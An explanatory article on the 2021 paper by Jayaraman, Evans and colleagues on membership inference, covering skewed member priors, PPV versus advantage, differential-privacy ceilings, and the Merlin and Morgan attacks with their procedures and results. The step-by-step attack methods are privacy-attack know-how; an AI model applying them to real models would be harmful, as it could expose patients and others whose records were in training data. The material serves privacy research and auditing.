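# Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions: The 2021 Paper by David Evans and Colleagues

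## What is membership inference, and why does it matter how rare members are?

A membership inference attack is a way to guess whether a given record was in a machine-learning model's training set. The attacker already has the record, such as a hospital file or a year of someone's purchases, and has some access to the trained model, often only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs. Records in the training set are called members, and all others are called non-members. Researchers also run these attacks on their own models to test privacy, because a successful attack means the model leaks information about the people whose records it was trained on.

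For several years, researchers mostly tested membership inference on pools in which half the records were members. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2021) argued that this gives misleading results, because when exposure would hurt someone, members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might suspect.

### How a model exposes its training records

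Training adjusts a model until its errors on the training records are small. The error on one record is called the per-instance loss, and it tends to be lower for records the model trained on. The difference depends largely on how much the model overfits, meaning that it fits the training records much better than new records from the same source. If a model is right about nearly every training record and wrong about a third of new ones, a confident correct output is some evidence that the record is a member.

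In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the link on one set of shopping records. They grouped the records into between 2 and 100 purchase styles and used a Google service to train models to predict a record's style. With 2 styles, the model was 99.9% accurate on its training records and 98.4% accurate on new ones. Only 50.5% of the records that the attack called members really were, about the same as random guessing. With 100 styles, the model's accuracy on new records fell to 65.9%, and 93.5% of the records that the attack called members really were.

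A very simple attack labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The share of members it correctly labels equals the model's training accuracy, and the share of non-members it wrongly labels equals the model's accuracy on new records. The difference between these shares is therefore the gap between the two accuracies, which is 34 percentage points for the model with 100 styles. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved a general version of this result and concluded that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible. They also showed that overfitting isn't necessary, by building a training procedure that plants membership information in a model's outputs on special inputs. An accomplice who knew how to generate those inputs could recover nearly the whole training set, while the model lost less than five percentage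 points of accuracy. Even in models trained without such tampering, the size of the gap alone doesn't determine how much leaks. Shokri and colleagues found that a Google-trained model leaked more than an Amazon-trained one with a wider gap.

Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a model's training set consists of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's file was in it reveals their diagnosis. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where the training set is the list of patients with symptoms admitted to a hospital, and the non-members are everyone else in the city or district. They care more about correct guesses of membership than of non-membership, because the risk comes from being exposed as a member. Hellmich (2026), describing a study in *Nature* for the Technical University of Munich, warns that the mere presence of a patient's data in a medical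 model can harm that patient if it gets into the wrong hands.

### The two attacks the paper builds on

Shokri and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only query the model and who receives, for each input, a list of probabilities, one per class. Those lists probably look different for members, but the attacker can't see how, because the training set is secret. The attacker therefore gathers data similar to the target's and trains shadow models on it to stand in for the target (10 to 100 in the main experiments). Having chosen the training sets, the attacker knows each shadow model's members. The attacker queries every shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of records it never trained on, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". These labelled outputs are used to train an inference model to tell the two kinds apart, with a separate version for each class. To test whether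 a record is a member, the attacker gives the inference model the target model's output on that record.

The attack can work without real data. In one experiment, the attacker invented shopping records by searching for inputs that the target model classified with high confidence. The attack was still right in 89.6% of its calls, compared with 93.5% with real data, but the share of members it found fell to about half.

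Yeom and colleagues proposed a much simpler attack. The attacker needs only the model's average loss over its training set, which developers often publish. The attacker queries the model once, computes the loss on the record and calls the record a member if that loss is below the average. This takes almost no computation, and the attack was only a little less precise than the one with shadow models. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, 87.4% of the records it called members were members, against more than 99% for the attack with shadow models. On the easier CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figures were 69.4% and 72 to 74%. Both attacks identified over 99% of the members.

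Both teams scored their attacks on balanced pools. Shokri and colleagues used equal numbers of members and non-members to make the guess as uncertain as possible, so coin flipping scores 50%. Yeom and colleagues built the balance into their definition of the attack, in which a fair coin decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or one from the general population. Balanced pools are a sensible way to test whether a model leaks at all, but whether an attacker could act on the leak depends on numbers they leave out, such as how rare members are.

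### The same attack on a larger pool

Suppose an attack correctly flags half of all members and wrongly flags 5% of all non-members. Its true positive rate (TPR) is then 50%, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. Neither rate changes if more records of the same kinds join the candidate pool, the set of records in which the attacker looks for members.

Suppose the attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it flags 500 of the members and 50 of the non-members. Then 500 of the 550 flagged records are members, so the attack's positive predictive value (PPV), also known as precision, is 91%. Now suppose the model, the attack and the members stay the same, but the pool is a city in an epidemic, where the members are 1,000 admitted patients and the non-members are the 100,000 other residents. The attack still flags 500 patients, but it also flags 5% of the other residents,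 which is 5,000 people. Only 500 of the 5,500 flagged records are now members, so the PPV drops to 9%.

| Members | Non-members | Prior p | γ | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% | 10 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.0% | 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |

The prior, p, is the probability that a record drawn from the candidate pool is a member. It can also be expressed as γ (gamma), the number of non-members per member, which equals (1 − p)/p. A balanced pool has γ = 1. The whole table follows from the formula PPV = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR). Membership advantage, the score Yeom and colleagues proposed, is TPR minus FPR, which is 45 percentage points in every row.

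The formula also gives a rough estimate of how older attacks would perform when members are rarer. If the loss attack on CIFAR-100 caught nearly all members, and 87.4% of the records it flagged in a balanced pool were members, it must have flagged about 14% of the non-members. At those rates, its PPV would have been about 41% with ten non-members per member, and between 6 and 7% with a hundred.

A PPV of 9% is a poor basis for accusing anyone, but the model still leaks information, because a flagged resident in the last row is about nine times more likely than a random resident to have been a patient. The value of p also depends on the attacker's situation, which the model's developer doesn't control. Someone who saw a neighbour leave in an ambulance is working with a much smaller pool than the whole city, so the first row may describe that attacker better than the last.

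### Differential privacy

The main formal protection against such attacks is differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probabilities of a training procedure's outputs. The privacy loss budget, ε (epsilon), sets this limit. No probability may grow by more than a factor of e^ε, except for a tiny failure probability, δ, allowed in the usual version for deep learning. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so an outcome with a chance of 1 in 10,000 without the record could be almost certain with it. Developers typically obtain the guarantee by adding random noise during training. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, and a successful attack shows the minimum that a model actually leaks.

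### Where the paper came from

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained models with ε from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran both earlier attacks on them. They found a very wide gap between the most leakage that differential privacy allows and the leakage the attacks achieved. Where the models were accurate enough to be useful, ε was so large that the privacy guarantee was almost meaningless, yet the attacks extracted relatively little.

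Those attacks used a pool of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Jayaraman and Evans also wrote that only a PPV above 0.5 matters to an attacker, which is true only for a balanced pool. In the city above, a PPV of 50% would be about fifty times the base rate. They explained that they chose a balanced pool to study high-risk cases, and acknowledged that a skewed prior might mean less leakage even at large ε and that future attacks might well infer more.

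The 2021 paper addresses these open questions. Jayaraman and Evans, both at the University of Virginia, wrote it with their colleague Katherine Knipmeyer and with Lingxiao Wang and Quanquan Gu of the University of California, Los Angeles. They posted a first version online in May 2020, and the final text appeared in the journal *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, in the second issue of 2021.

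Jayaraman and colleagues addressed three problems in earlier work. The first was the balanced pool, for which they proposed a measure based on PPV, along with mathematical limits on it under differential privacy. The second was the fixed threshold, the cut-off that turns an attack's score into a yes or no. The loss attack sets its cut-off at the average training loss regardless of the attacker's goal, and the inference model of Shokri and colleagues labels a record a member whenever its confidence is above 50%. But an attacker who wants to avoid false alarms would choose a much stricter cut-off and accept missing most of the members, so testing only the default setting can make a model look safer than it is. The third problem was that existing attacks were too weak to find members reliably when members were rare, so the paper introduced two new attacks, Merlin and Morgan, which use how the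 loss changes near a record.

### Others with similar doubts

Bauer and Bindschaedler (2020) made a similar point in *Towards Realistic Membership Inferences*, a study of surveys that publish only aggregate results, presented at the computer security conference ACSAC. They first applied existing attacks unchanged and found that the attacks' assumptions gave a misleading picture of the risk. Under more realistic conditions the attacks still succeeded, but only a small subset of individuals was highly vulnerable. According to the paper, an attacker who wants few false positives should try only when there is already reason to think that the target took part, meaning that p is already high. However, it was possible to infer with high accuracy which hospitals, rather than which people, had contributed data.

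Rezaei and Liu made a blunter criticism in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, presented at CVPR 2021, a computer vision conference. They objected that papers on the subject reported accuracy, precision and recall (another name for TPR) but left out the false positive rate. To show why this matters, they reproduced a published attack on models trained on CIFAR-100. Against one network, the attack had a precision of 87%, but it wrongly flagged 64% of the non-members. The pool held five members for every non-member, because the data set comes split that way, so a rule that calls every record a member would have had a precision of 83%. The attack's precision was 58% on a balanced pool and 21% on a pool with five non-members per member. Non-members would outnumber members by far more than that if the members were a hospital's patients and the pool were its whole city.

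So some evaluations favored the attacker even more than a balanced pool would. Researchers have also been slow to stop using balanced priors. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) still count them among the flaws in tests of a leading later attack.

Rezaei and Liu judged the attacks "fundamentally impractical" because of their high false positive rates. They saw no practical way to estimate the true ratio of members to non-members, so they preferred measures that depend less on it. Jayaraman and colleagues instead varied the ratio, and they took the failure of the old attacks as a reason to look for better ones.

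## How should the risk be measured when most candidates are not members?

The existing definition of an attack fixed the ratio of members to non-members at one to one, so Jayaraman and colleagues changed the definition so that they could study cases where members are rare.

### The membership experiment

The definition takes the form of a game, called the membership experiment:

1. A trainer draws a training set of n records at random from a population and trains a model on it.
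2. A coin comes up "member" with probability p.
3. On "member", the trainer picks a random record from the training set. Otherwise the trainer draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell. The attacker also knows n, p, the training procedure and the statistical distribution of the population.

Yeom and colleagues used the same steps but fixed p at one half. Letting p vary is the only substantive change, but it means that how often the attacker wins is no longer a good measure of the risk. An attacker who can't see the model wins half the time when p is one half, whatever the strategy, but can win 99% of the time when p is 1% by always answering "non-member".

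Yeom and colleagues defined membership advantage as twice the attacker's probability of winning, minus one. When a candidate is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, the attacker wins with probability ½ TPR + ½ (1 − FPR), so the advantage equals TPR − FPR. The two expressions can differ when the odds are uneven. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being a member, an attacker who always answers "non-member" wins 99% of the time, so the original definition gives an advantage of 98%, while TPR − FPR is zero. TPR − FPR is the better measure here because the attacker has learned nothing.

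But TPR − FPR stays the same however many non-members of the same kind join the pool, while PPV, or TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR), falls. Writing that formula as odds shows why:

odds that a flagged record is a member = (1/γ) × (TPR / FPR)

The candidate pool determines 1/γ, and the attack determines TPR / FPR. For a given pool, PPV therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates. Advantage depends on their difference, so two attacks can have the same advantage but very different PPVs. The attack in the city example has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, which gives a PPV of 9%. An attack with a TPR of 45.1% and an FPR of 0.1% would have the same advantage but a PPV of 82% in that city.

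Jayaraman and colleagues saw the same divergence in an experiment on shopping records. As γ went from 0.1 to 10, the loss attack's advantage barely changed, while its best PPV fell from 96.5% to 21.2%.

### The ceiling that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy makes it possible to calculate a ceiling on these scores for every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee covers any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set O of models that training might produce:

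Pr[training on one set gives a model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on the other gives a model in O] + δ

Jayaraman and colleagues trained on 10,000 records and set the failure probability, δ, to 10^−5, following the convention that δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of training records.

To turn this into a limit on attacks, let O be all the models that would lead the attacker to flag a certain record. If the record was in the training set, the chance of getting such a model is the TPR. If it wasn't, the chance is the FPR, written α. So the TPR can be at most e^ε × α + δ, and the share of members that the attack misses is at least 1 − δ − e^ε × α. Now apply the guarantee to the models outside O, with the two training sets swapped. This gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε × (share missed) + δ, so the attack must also miss at least e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − α). Since the share can't be negative, the lowest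 possible rate of missed members is the largest of three numbers:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α, e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − α)}

This is the trade-off function, which Jayaraman and colleagues took from earlier work that treats an attack as a statistical hypothesis test. Under perfect privacy, f(α) = 1 − α, so the attack flags members and non-members at the same rate. Raising ε or δ lowers f, which allows an attack to miss fewer members at the same false positive rate α.

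Both of the paper's theorems follow quickly. An attack with false positive rate α has a TPR of at most 1 − f(α). Subtracting α gives the limit on advantage:

advantage ≤ 1 − f(α) − α

At a fixed FPR, PPV rises with TPR, so putting the highest possible TPR into the formula for PPV gives its limit:

PPV ≤ (1 − f(α)) / (1 − f(α) + γ × α)

Yeom and colleagues had proved that advantage is at most e^ε − 1 when δ is zero, but this limit is above 100%, and therefore useless, once ε exceeds about 0.69. The limit of Jayaraman and colleagues always stays below 100% and allows for a positive δ. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, had already lowered the limit to 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ). At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the formula of Yeom and colleagues gives 172%, that of Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues gives 63%, and that of Jayaraman and colleagues gives at most 46% across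 all values of α. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved a formula for this maximum, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1). According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), an attacker can reach this maximum in some cases, so no lower limit can be proved from ε and δ alone.

### What the ceiling means for rare members

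Jayaraman and colleagues give an example with ε = 5, δ = 10^−5, α = 0.01 and γ = 100. Here e^ε × α is about 1.48, which makes the middle term of f negative, so the last term gives f(α) = e^(−5) × 0.98999, or about 0.0067. The attack can catch up to 99.3% of the members, with an advantage of up to 0.98, but its PPV can be at most 0.993 / (0.993 + 1), or just under 0.5. They compare this to a coin toss and conclude that advantage "grossly overestimates" the threat. That conclusion goes too far, because nearly even odds are a large gain for an attacker who started with odds of 1 to 100.

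A false positive rate of 1% isn't the attacker's best choice in this example either. Take δ = 0 and any α up to 1 / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.67% for ε = 5. The middle term of f is then the largest, so 1 − f(α) is simply e^ε × α. Put into the limit on PPV, α cancels:

PPV ≤ e^ε × α / (e^ε × α + γ × α) = e^ε / (e^ε + γ)

The limit is lower for larger α, so this cap holds for every attack at every threshold. The odds of membership start at 1 to γ, and seeing the model can multiply them by at most e^ε, to e^ε to γ. In *Bounding Membership Inference*, Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) proved the same cap differently, by pairing every possible training set that contains the record with the same set without it.

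The table shows both ceilings for δ = 0. The row for ε = 0 represents perfect privacy, where flagging a candidate as a member leaves the probability of membership at its prior value.

| ε | Advantage, by Yeom and colleagues' formula | Advantage, highest possible | PPV cap at γ = 1 | PPV cap at γ = 10 | PPV cap at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 5% | 52% | 10% | 1.1% |
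| 1 | no limit | 46% | 73% | 21% | 2.6% |
| 5 | no limit | 98.7% | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| 10 | no limit | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

At ε = 1, the rarity of members protects them well. If a pool has a hundred non-members for each member, an attack that flags someone as a member is wrong at least 97% of the time. At ε = 10, the same rarity makes little difference to the guarantee. Developers who need a privacy budget that large to get an accurate model can't rely on the guarantee, even when members are this rare.

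Thudi and colleagues also noticed that a developer has some control over p. If a company holds far more data than it needs, it can train on a random 1% of it. Even an attacker who knows everyone in the company's files then starts from a prior of 1%, and at ε = 2 the PPV can't exceed 6.9%. In their tests on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, sampling fewer records weakened a strong attack much more than lowering ε did, though it also left less data for training.

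### Where the ceiling fails

With a positive δ, the cap on PPV disappears for attacks that flag almost nobody. At a small false positive rate α, the highest possible TPR is e^ε × α + δ. As α approaches zero, the false alarms vanish but δ remains, so the limit on PPV approaches δ / δ, or 100%. For ε = 1, γ = 100 and δ = 10^−5, the limit is 2.7% when α is 1 in 10,000, 11% at 1 in a million, and 51% at 1 in 10 million.

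Thudi and colleagues showed that this isn't just a weakness of the proof. In their example, a model had a single weight, and a record had a 50% chance of being in the training set. Including the record lowered the weight by 1, and the training added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4, enough for ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5. An attacker who answers "member" only when the weight is extremely low can push the PPV as close to 100% as desired. But such weights are so rare that by the time the PPV passes 73%, the cap for ε = 1 without δ, the attack catches the record in only about 1 of every 9,000 training runs that include it. For an attack that finds even 1 in 1,000 members, a δ of 10^−5 raises the cap only from 2.65% to 2.67% when ε = 1 and γ = 100.

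A more serious limitation is that the experiment draws members and non-members independently from one population. Humphries and colleagues argue that real training sets often violate this assumption, for instance when all the members come from one hospital. Differential privacy limits what one record can reveal, but similar records can together reveal what the members have in common. When Humphries and colleagues divided data into members and non-members with a clustering algorithm, ordinary attacks could identify the members perfectly, even on models trained with differential privacy. The epidemic example that Jayaraman and colleagues use to motivate their work may well violate the assumption too, because patients admitted with symptoms differ from the rest of the city. An attacker might therefore exceed the ceiling without learning anything from an individual's own record.

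### The case for true positive rates at low false positive rates

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, were also dissatisfied with balanced accuracy but proposed a different remedy. They compare two attacks. Attack A is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but attack A exposes some people completely, while attack B is practically useless. Averages can also mislead on real models. The loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60% on a CIFAR-10 model, yet among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members.

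Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer this to precision and recall (PPV and TPR) because it is "independent of the (often unknown) prevalence of members". This is a fair objection to PPV, and close to the one Rezaei and Liu raised. Because PPV depends on prevalence, PPV figures from papers that use different pools aren't directly comparable.

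Still, PPV works just as well on their example. If the attacker acts only on attack A's certain cases, there are no false positives, and PPV is 100% in any pool. Attack B flags 50.05% of members and 49.95% of non-members. With a hundred non-members per member, its PPV is 0.992%, against 0.990% for picking people at random. Advantage does not distinguish the two attacks, since it is 0.1 percentage points for both when attack A's random guesses are included.

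A low FPR also means little unless the makeup of the candidate pool is known. Suppose an attack finds 10% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Its PPV is 99% in a balanced pool, 50% at γ = 100 and 9% at γ = 1,000. To reach a PPV of 90% at γ = 1,000 while still finding 10% of members, it would need an FPR of about 0.001%. Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that anyone who knows the prevalence can convert precision and recall into TPR and FPR, and the reverse conversion works too.

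TPR and FPR describe the attack, while PPV is the share of its positive results that are correct in a given pool. It is most useful to report both rates at several thresholds and convert them to PPV for a range of γ, which doesn't require knowing the true γ. PPV alone can hide that an attack found only a handful of members. The conversion needs a good estimate of the FPR, which takes many non-members. In a test with 10,000 non-members, one false alarm gives an FPR of 0.01%. If the attack finds 1% of members, a second false alarm would cut its estimated PPV at γ = 100 from 50% to 33%.

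A developer also needs the ratio of the rates to check a claimed ε. With δ = 0, TPR can be at most e^ε × FPR, so if an attack has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, ε must be at least 2.3. For the same attack, a formula that Erlingsson and colleagues derived from advantage alone gives a lower bound of only 0.6.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The false discovery rate is the expected share of non-members among the flagged records, or roughly one minus the PPV. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, built a procedure that can be added to existing attacks to keep this rate below a level the attacker chooses in advance. The attacker doesn't need to know γ.

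The attacker sets aside some records known to be non-members and scores them with the attack. Each candidate's p-value is the share of these scores, counting the candidate's own, that indicate membership at least as strongly as the candidate's. A true non-member has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 5% or less if the candidate and the set-aside records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This alone controls only the FPR, so the attacker next sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and applies a standard correction. The attacker can flag k of N candidates at level q only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most q × k / N.

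This cut-off adjusts to the pool. When members are rare, few candidates have very small p-values, so k stays small and the cut-off stays strict. Zhao and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most q times the share of non-members in the pool, so it can't exceed q whatever γ is.

The procedure does need a lot of data when members are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,100 candidates are members and the attacker tolerates a false discovery rate of 10%. To flag 50 records, the attacker needs p-values of about 0.0005 or less. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of known non-members set aside, so the attacker needs about 2,000 of them. Flagging just one record could take about 100,000.

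Zhao and colleagues report false discovery rates only for pools in which 25% or 50% of the records were non-members, so their tests don't show how the procedure performs when members are rare. The rate mostly stayed below the chosen level. In one test of a strong attack, with a half-non-member pool and a level of 15%, the measured rate was 14.5%. This was below the level but nearly twice the theorem's limit of 7.5% for such a pool, so one of the theorem's assumptions probably didn't hold exactly. Exchangeability is an obvious candidate, and it would be even harder to satisfy in the epidemic, where the known non-members might differ from the other people in the pool.

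*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models under the name "false identification rate". It criticises TPR at a low FPR for being an average that guarantees nothing about any individual inference, much as Carlini and colleagues had criticised accuracy. But a false discovery rate is also an average, taken over the flagged records, some of which may be far less certain than others. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the probability of membership that works with any prior, but they still define a successful attack using the balanced game, in which a fair coin decides whether the record is a member.

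## How do the Merlin and Morgan attacks work, and what did they achieve?

A real attacker has to choose a threshold without knowing who the members are, so Jayaraman and colleagues began with a procedure for choosing it. The procedure works for both old and new attacks.

### Choosing the threshold

The attacker practises on a substitute model. The procedure assumes that the attacker can draw records from the same population as the target's training set, and knows the model's architecture, its training procedure, the number of training records and the prior p. It has four steps:

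1. Draw a new training set of the same size and train a practice model on it in the same way.
2. Put together a candidate pool for the practice model, in which a share p of the records are members.
3. Run the attack on this pool. Among the thresholds with a false positive rate of at most α, choose the φ with the highest true positive rate.
4. Use that φ against the target model.

An attacker who wants the highest PPV or advantage repeats step 3 for many values of α and keeps the best threshold. Jebreel and colleagues criticize tests of a later attack for setting thresholds on the target's own data, which makes an attack look stronger than it is. Choosing thresholds on a separate model avoids this.

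On Purchase-100X, a set of shopping records, the procedure raised the advantage of Yeom and colleagues' loss attack from 34 to 62 percentage points. In a balanced pool, the attack with its original threshold (the average training loss, about 0.0001) caught 63.7% of the members and wrongly flagged 29.9% of the non-members. With a threshold of 0.0006, it caught 99.2% and wrongly flagged 37.3%. PPV improved much less, from 68.1% to 73.0% at best.

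No threshold could make the loss attack precise, because about 959 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero. Even the strictest threshold flags all of them, so the false positive rate can't go below about 10%, and no threshold works for an attacker who will accept only 1%. With ten non-members per member, a 10% false positive rate produces as many false positives as there are members. PPV then can't exceed 50%, even if the attack identifies every member.

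### Merlin

Merlin, short for "Measuring Relative Loss In Neighborhood", tests how the loss changes when the attacker alters the record slightly:

1. Query the model with the record and compute the loss.
2. Add a small random number to every feature, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.01, and compute the loss again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 100 noisy copies, each made from the original record. The share of copies with a higher loss than the original is the Merlin ratio.
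4. Flag the record as a member if the ratio is at least φ.

The attack needs 101 queries per record, compared with one for the loss attack, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals. It does require the model to accept unusual inputs. For example, the noise turns the yes-or-no values in the shopping records into fractions.

The idea behind Merlin is that training lowers the loss at the training records. In an overfitted model, a member should therefore lie near a local minimum of the loss, where almost any small change to the record should raise it. For a non-member, a small change should be as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

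The measurements support this only loosely. On Purchase-100X, the average Merlin ratio was 0.57 for members and 0.52 for non-members, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 in each group. On Texas-100, a set of hospital records, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65, so noise raised the loss of non-members about two times in three. If noise were equally likely to raise or lower each non-member's loss, about one non-member in 100 million would reach a ratio of 0.78, but about 0.7% of those in Purchase-100X did. Non-members can evidently lie near local minima too. Merlin works because members are much more common than non-members among the records with the highest ratios.

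Merlin therefore performs poorly on average but well at strict thresholds. Its highest advantage on Purchase-100X was 21 percentage points, a third of the loss attack's. But with a false positive limit of 1%, which the loss attack couldn't meet, Merlin identified 4.2% of the members with a PPV of 85%. At its strictest threshold, a ratio of 0.88, PPV rose to 93.4%, but Merlin identified only about 0.1% of the members.

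### Morgan

Morgan ("Measuring lOss, Relatively Greater Around Neighborhood") combines Merlin with the loss attack. It flags a record as a member only if its loss is between a lower threshold φL and an upper threshold φU and its Merlin ratio is at least φM. On Purchase-100X, these thresholds were about 0.000034, 0.0006 and 0.88.

The upper threshold excludes records with high loss, as the loss attack does, but the lower one excludes the records that the loss attack ranks as most likely to be members. Jayaraman and colleagues explain that a record with an extremely low loss is near a global minimum, the lowest value the loss can take anywhere. Noise can hardly lower such a loss further, so the Merlin ratio may be high whether or not the model trained on the record. Models also reach near-zero loss on many new records that are easy to classify. On Purchase-100X, when the loss attack flagged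 only records with zero loss, it flagged an average of 6.7% of members and 5.7% of non-members, so zero loss is almost no evidence of membership.

The attacker uses the practice model to choose the combination of all three thresholds with the highest PPV. If several values of φL give the same PPV, the attacker takes the lowest, which identifies the most members.

This explanation doesn't fit every data set. On CIFAR-100, the collection of small pictures, Morgan's thresholds selected losses between 2.7 and 3.7. The average training loss was about 2.0, so the original loss attack would have called all these records non-members. A loss of 2.7 means the model gave the correct class a probability of less than 7%, which is far from a global minimum. Morgan flagged only about two records per run, all of them members. Ten correct calls in a row are unlikely to be luck in a balanced pool, but there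 must be a different reason for excluding lower losses.

### The experiments

For each data set, Jayaraman and colleagues trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on 10,000 records. They repeated every experiment five times, training a new target model each time. The table shows the models' accuracy and Morgan's results in a balanced pool.

| Data set | Records available | What the model predicts | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Morgan's PPV | Members found, of 10,000 |
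|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100X | about 300,000 shoppers | one of 100 purchase styles | 100% | 71% | 98.0% | 11 |
| Texas-100 | 67,000 hospital patients | one of 100 main procedures | 100% | 53% | 95.7% | 55 |
| RCV1X | 420,000 Reuters articles | one of 52 topics | 100% | 84% | 100% | 41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 pictures | one of 100 kinds of object | 48% | 18% | 100% | 2 |

To test cases where members are a smaller share of the records, they kept the 10,000 members and added more non-members. The target and practice models need separate data, so a test takes (γ + 1) × 20,000 records, or 220,000 at γ = 10. Only Purchase-100X and RCV1X were large enough. The next table compares the highest average PPV each attack reached with the PPV of picking records at random.

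| Data set | γ | Random picks | Loss attack (Yeom) | Shadow-model attack (Shokri) | Merlin | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100X | 1 | 50% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| Purchase-100X | 10 | 9.1% | 21.2% | 33.1% | 69.7% | 97.5% |
| RCV1X | 1 | 50% | 57.9% | 91.7% | 98.8% | 100% |
| RCV1X | 10 | 9.1% | 12.2% | 67.3% | 74.3% | 93.0% |

Morgan had the highest PPV in every row, and its lead was widest where members were rare. The older attacks' results in imbalanced pools varied more than the paper suggests when it concludes that previous attacks fail there. On RCV1X at γ = 10, the shadow-model attack reached a PPV of 67.3%, more than seven times the base rate. Merlin's PPV was only seven points higher, with a standard deviation of 16 points across runs. Jayaraman and colleagues included the shadow-model figures for γ = 10 in their online version but left them out of the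 journal version because the attack took so much computation to run.

Jayaraman and colleagues also strengthened the loss attack by giving each class its own loss threshold, following Song and Mittal. In balanced pools, this raised the attack's best PPV from 76% to 92% on Texas-100, from 58% to 93% on RCV1X and from 73% to 81% on CIFAR-100, but it hardly helped on Purchase-100X. On CIFAR-100, the modified attack beat Merlin, which reached 75%. On Texas-100, the two attacks had the same PPV, but the modified loss attack found 11.2% of the members, compared with 0.3% for Merlin. Morgan's PPV on Texas-100 was about four points higher, but it found only 55 members, compared with about 1,100 for the modified loss attack. An attacker who can tolerate a slightly lower PPV would therefore prefer the modified loss attack on Texas-100.

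### Pools with more than ten non-members per member

Jayaraman and colleagues tested γ values no higher than 10. They write that Morgan still exposes some members with close to 100% PPV above that, but γ could easily be 100 or 1,000 in the epidemic they use as an example.

The results on Purchase-100X give a rough estimate of Morgan's PPV at higher values of γ. A PPV of 97.5% means the odds that a flagged record is a member are 39 to 1. The odds before the attack were 1 to 10, so Morgan's true positive rate must have been about 390 times its false positive rate. If that ratio stayed the same, PPV would be about 80% at γ = 100 and 28% at γ = 1,000.

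The ratio of 390 is very uncertain. Morgan found about eight members per run at γ = 10, with an average PPV of 97.5% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Five runs would give those PPV figures if four had no false alarms and the fifth had one among eight flagged records. The estimate may therefore depend on a single false alarm among five pools of 100,000 non-members, and one more or one fewer would change it greatly.

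An attacker facing a larger pool could also choose new thresholds. In principle this shouldn't matter, because adding non-members of the same kind divides the odds by the same factor at every threshold, so the best threshold stays the best. In practice, a larger practice pool contains more of the rare non-members that look like members, which helps the attacker find a better threshold. The step from γ = 1 to γ = 10 shows how far such estimates can miss:

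- For the loss attack on Purchase-100X, which flags thousands of records, the balanced result predicts a PPV of 21.3% at γ = 10. The measured value was 21.2%.
- For Morgan on the same data, the prediction is 83%, well below the measured 97.5%.
- For Merlin on RCV1X, the prediction is 89%, well above the measured 74.3%.

So Morgan could do better or worse than 80% at γ = 100. A direct test with training sets of this size would need about two million records, nearly five times as many as RCV1X contains.

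### Models trained with differential privacy

Jayaraman and colleagues also attacked models trained with differential privacy. They clipped the gradients, which limits how much one record can change the model in a training step, and added Gaussian noise. On Purchase-100X in a balanced pool, Morgan's best PPV was 71.4% at ε = 1, 95.0% at ε = 10 and 93.3% at ε = 100. The loss attack reached only about 60% at ε = 10 and ε = 100. On the other three data sets, Morgan's PPV at ε = 10 was about 77%.

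The results behind these averages varied widely between runs. The 95.0% average has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is consistent with four runs with a PPV of 100% and one with 75%. On Texas-100 at ε = 1, Morgan averaged 85.6%, although the privacy guarantee limits PPV to about 73% in a balanced pool unless an attack flags almost no records. The excess is probably due to chance in a handful of records.

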